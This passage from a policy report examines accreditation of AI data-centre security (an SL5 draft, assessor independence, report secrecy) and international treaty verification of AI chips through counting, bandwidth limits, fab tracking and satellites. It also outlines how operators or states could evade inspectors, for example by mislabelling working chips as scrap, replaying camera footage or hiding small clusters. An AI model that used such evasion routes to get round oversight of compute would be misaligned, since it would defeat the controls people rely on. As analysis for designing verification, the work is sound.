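| Operator | The SL5 draft's accreditation procedure | Knows the site and admits no outsiders | Judges its own work |

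The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues proposes self-accreditation by the company's own security officer, whereas a government official accredits the rooms that hold classified US intelligence. Self-accreditation lets companies start without waiting for a government scheme, but the security officer works for executives who may want to begin a training run before the shielding is finished.

A private certifier would be more independent, though less so in a very small market. If only five companies needed SL5 certificates and one certifier served them all equally, each would provide a fifth of its income from this work, so refusing one of them a certificate would be expensive. A government could reduce the pressure to approve by assigning assessors to sites and paying them from a fund that all operators pay into. Accreditation also helps, because the certifier has to show an outside body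 that it is competent and impartial.

Access is a problem even for an assessor with no financial ties to the operator. Under the SL5 draft's escort rule, the people whose work is under review would escort an outside assessor around the site, and the operator would log everything the assessor did. The operator could vet the assessor to the highest level, but it would then be deciding who may inspect it. A government clearance that the operator had to accept would avoid this, at least for assessors from the same country.

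Intelligence services have the clearances and the best knowledge of state attackers. Belfield expects that companies aiming for RAND's two highest levels may need their help. But an agency that collects foreign intelligence may prefer to keep a newly discovered flaw secret and exploit it elsewhere, rather than tell the operator to fix it. Foreign customers might also wonder whether the agency had left itself a way in. Intelligence services should probably brief the assessors on likely attacks rather than issue certificates that foreign buyers have to trust.

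The most credible arrangement is probably the one BSI already uses, in which a separate laboratory examines the site and a public body decides whether to issue the certificate. The public body would have to hire people who understand AI clusters, or borrow them from laboratories that also work for the operators.

Nobody has published the cost of certifying an AI data centre. Belfield argues that complying with rules aimed only at the largest training runs would add a small fraction to development costs. GlobalFoundries' spending in Dresden is consistent with that, but a fab, unlike an AI data centre, does not have to vet foreign assessors or let them test software that handles a model's weights.

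### How much the report should reveal

A thorough assessment report would be useful to a thief, because it might record how long guards take to answer an alarm, which administrator accounts can change the outbound data limit, and which faults the operator has not yet corrected. Keeping the report secret protects the site, but customers then cannot tell a demanding assessment from a lenient one.

The withdrawn US rule would have settled this in the government's favour, because the assessor's yearly attestation had to be available to the export bureau but did not have to be published. A certifier could serve customers by publishing the certificate's boundary, class of attacker, dates and exclusions, along with the assessor's name, and by showing the open faults to a customer's own assessor under a confidentiality agreement. The public details wouldn't help an intruder much, but they would at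 least let a customer see whether the certificate covered the servers or only the building.

The certifier's files also need protection. If one organisation assessed 20 data centres and kept the detailed reports on its network, an attacker could learn the weaknesses of all of them with one break-in. Assessors could leave the most sensitive findings in a file at each site and keep only a digital fingerprint of it, which would reveal any later changes. That would work with a cooperative operator, but an operator under suspicion could claim to have lost the file, so international inspectors would need their own copy.

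### What a treaty would ask of sites

An agreement to limit AI development would require knowing where the chips are and what they are being used for. In Scher and Thiergart's simplest method, international inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. This could start immediately if governments allowed it. More automated methods need less access but more development, as the table shows. The table's estimates for fabs and satellites come from *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), and the others come from Scher and Thiergart.

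| Measure | Feasibility | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Possible now | States have to admit them |
| Chips report their own location | Needs new chips or an added processor | Anyone who extracts a chip's key can fake its location |
| Limits on data between groups of chips | Probably needs only minor changes to existing technology | Inspectors have to monitor the hardware |
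| A secure processor added to existing chips | One version might take less than two years to design and test | It has to resist tampering by a state |
| Inspectors re-run part of the declared work | Needs years of preparation | Both sides have to trust the data centre that does it |
| Tracking chips from fab to data centre | Sufficient today if states accept it | Covert fabs may become possible later |
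| Finding undeclared sites by satellite | Reliable above about 10 megawatts | May fail for smaller sites |

Keeping a chip count correct is harder than making the first count, because failed chips have to be removed. If 5% of the 471,000 processors at New Carlisle failed each year, about 23,550 would leave for repair or scrap, or some 65 a day. Scher and Thiergart give 5,000 chips as an example of a modest cluster that could join others in a large, hidden training run. Someone could assemble one in a year by labelling working chips as broken, if these made up about a fifth of the chips removed. Inspectors would have to watch the loading docks, test a sample of the discarded chips and witness their destruction.

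They would also need to know what the remaining chips were doing. A data centre could keep a register of its work and show that the unaccounted-for chip-hours were too few to train a prohibited model. Belfield describes one possible check, in which an auditor sends a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips. If a chip does not reply in time, it may be busy with undeclared work. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing.

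Another option is to limit the connections between chips. Inspectors might let 128 chips exchange data quickly with each other but allow the group only a slow link to the outside. The group could still answer users' questions, which takes little bandwidth, but it could not efficiently train a model with other groups, which requires exchanging much larger updates.

Fab monitoring is attractive because so few companies make and package advanced chips and their memory. Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking every new AI chip through fabrication, testing, packaging and installation, and halting production at any fab that inspectors cannot track. They compare eight proposals for international agreements, of which six include tracking chip production but only three include inspecting the fabs.

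If the checks at a declared data centre leave doubts, Koopmanschap and Barten's last resort is to switch it off and verify that it stays off. This makes them fairly confident about declared sites, but they are less confident about finding hidden ones. Epoch AI has located facilities that hold about 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, and has traced 15.7 million chips to their owners without always knowing where the chips are. It attributes 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China in general and the rest to smaller or unknown owners. Epoch AI concentrated on large sites, so a government with permits, informants and intelligence could find more.

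Scher and Thiergart conclude that verification is likely to be feasible even at short notice if governments are strongly committed and allow intrusive access. They acknowledge that most of the technical methods they describe need years of research. Their conclusion therefore depends largely on people being able to enter data centres, which may be what a suspicious state is least willing to allow.

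### What a security certificate could contribute

A certified site would already have much of the equipment and records that treaty inspectors need. Its mantraps would let people in one at a time, its delivery cameras would cover the trucks, and its inventory would list each server. A certified fab would also have records of every wafer and every piece of scrap. Inspectors could begin with these systems and spend less time learning how the site works.

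Inspectors could not rely on the existing records, because the operator controls them. A fab's managers could add a false entry for scrapped wafers, and a data centre's staff could replay old camera footage. Inspectors would need their own seals, their own cameras with signed recordings, and the right to arrive unannounced and compare the records with the items they list. If the security assessor had found that a plant counts its wafers correctly, inspectors could use that finding to decide where to look, but they would still have to count the wafers themselves.

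Political access might be easier to build on. ANSSI's certification of Hua Hong's fabs shows that a Chinese chip company will submit to a Western government's certification procedure when it wants access to a market. That certification was voluntary and involved security chips made on older processes. Belfield proposes a stronger commercial incentive, letting countries import advanced chips only if an international agency has certified their national system for regulating AI. The agency could later run trial audits of data centres. The certificate would apply to a country, so a secure building would not make up for weak national rules.

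Some security rules would obstruct treaty inspectors. The SL5 draft bars equipment with cameras or wireless devices from its most secure rooms, while a treaty might require cameras there. A US company would probably not clear a Chinese inspector at its highest vetting level, so it would escort the inspector everywhere and might refuse entry to the rooms with the model weights. Negotiators could agree on wired cameras that show only the racks and doors and that both sides examine before installation. The security standard would have to permit these cameras in advance, because otherwise an operator could lose its certificate by complying with the treaty.

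The limits on data transfers also have different boundaries. The SL5 draft puts its limit around an entire weight enclave, inside which a company may train models at full speed. A treaty limit meant to prevent training would have to surround much smaller groups of chips within the same building. Certifying the SL5 limit would therefore give an assessor no evidence about the treaty limit.

Strong security would still help treaty inspectors. If a model's weights cannot leave a data centre, inspectors know where every copy is running and can watch that site closely. Scher and Thiergart consider this a promising way to monitor deployed models. The method works only if the operator wants to keep the weights inside, and a state that planned to break the agreement could order the operator to take a copy out.

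A certificate also covers only sites whose operators apply for one. The 760 H100 processors that would reach the US export threshold need less than one megawatt, at roughly one kilowatt per chip. That is far below the size at which satellites reliably find a data centre. An operator who wanted to hide the chips could put them in an ordinary warehouse and not apply for a certificate.
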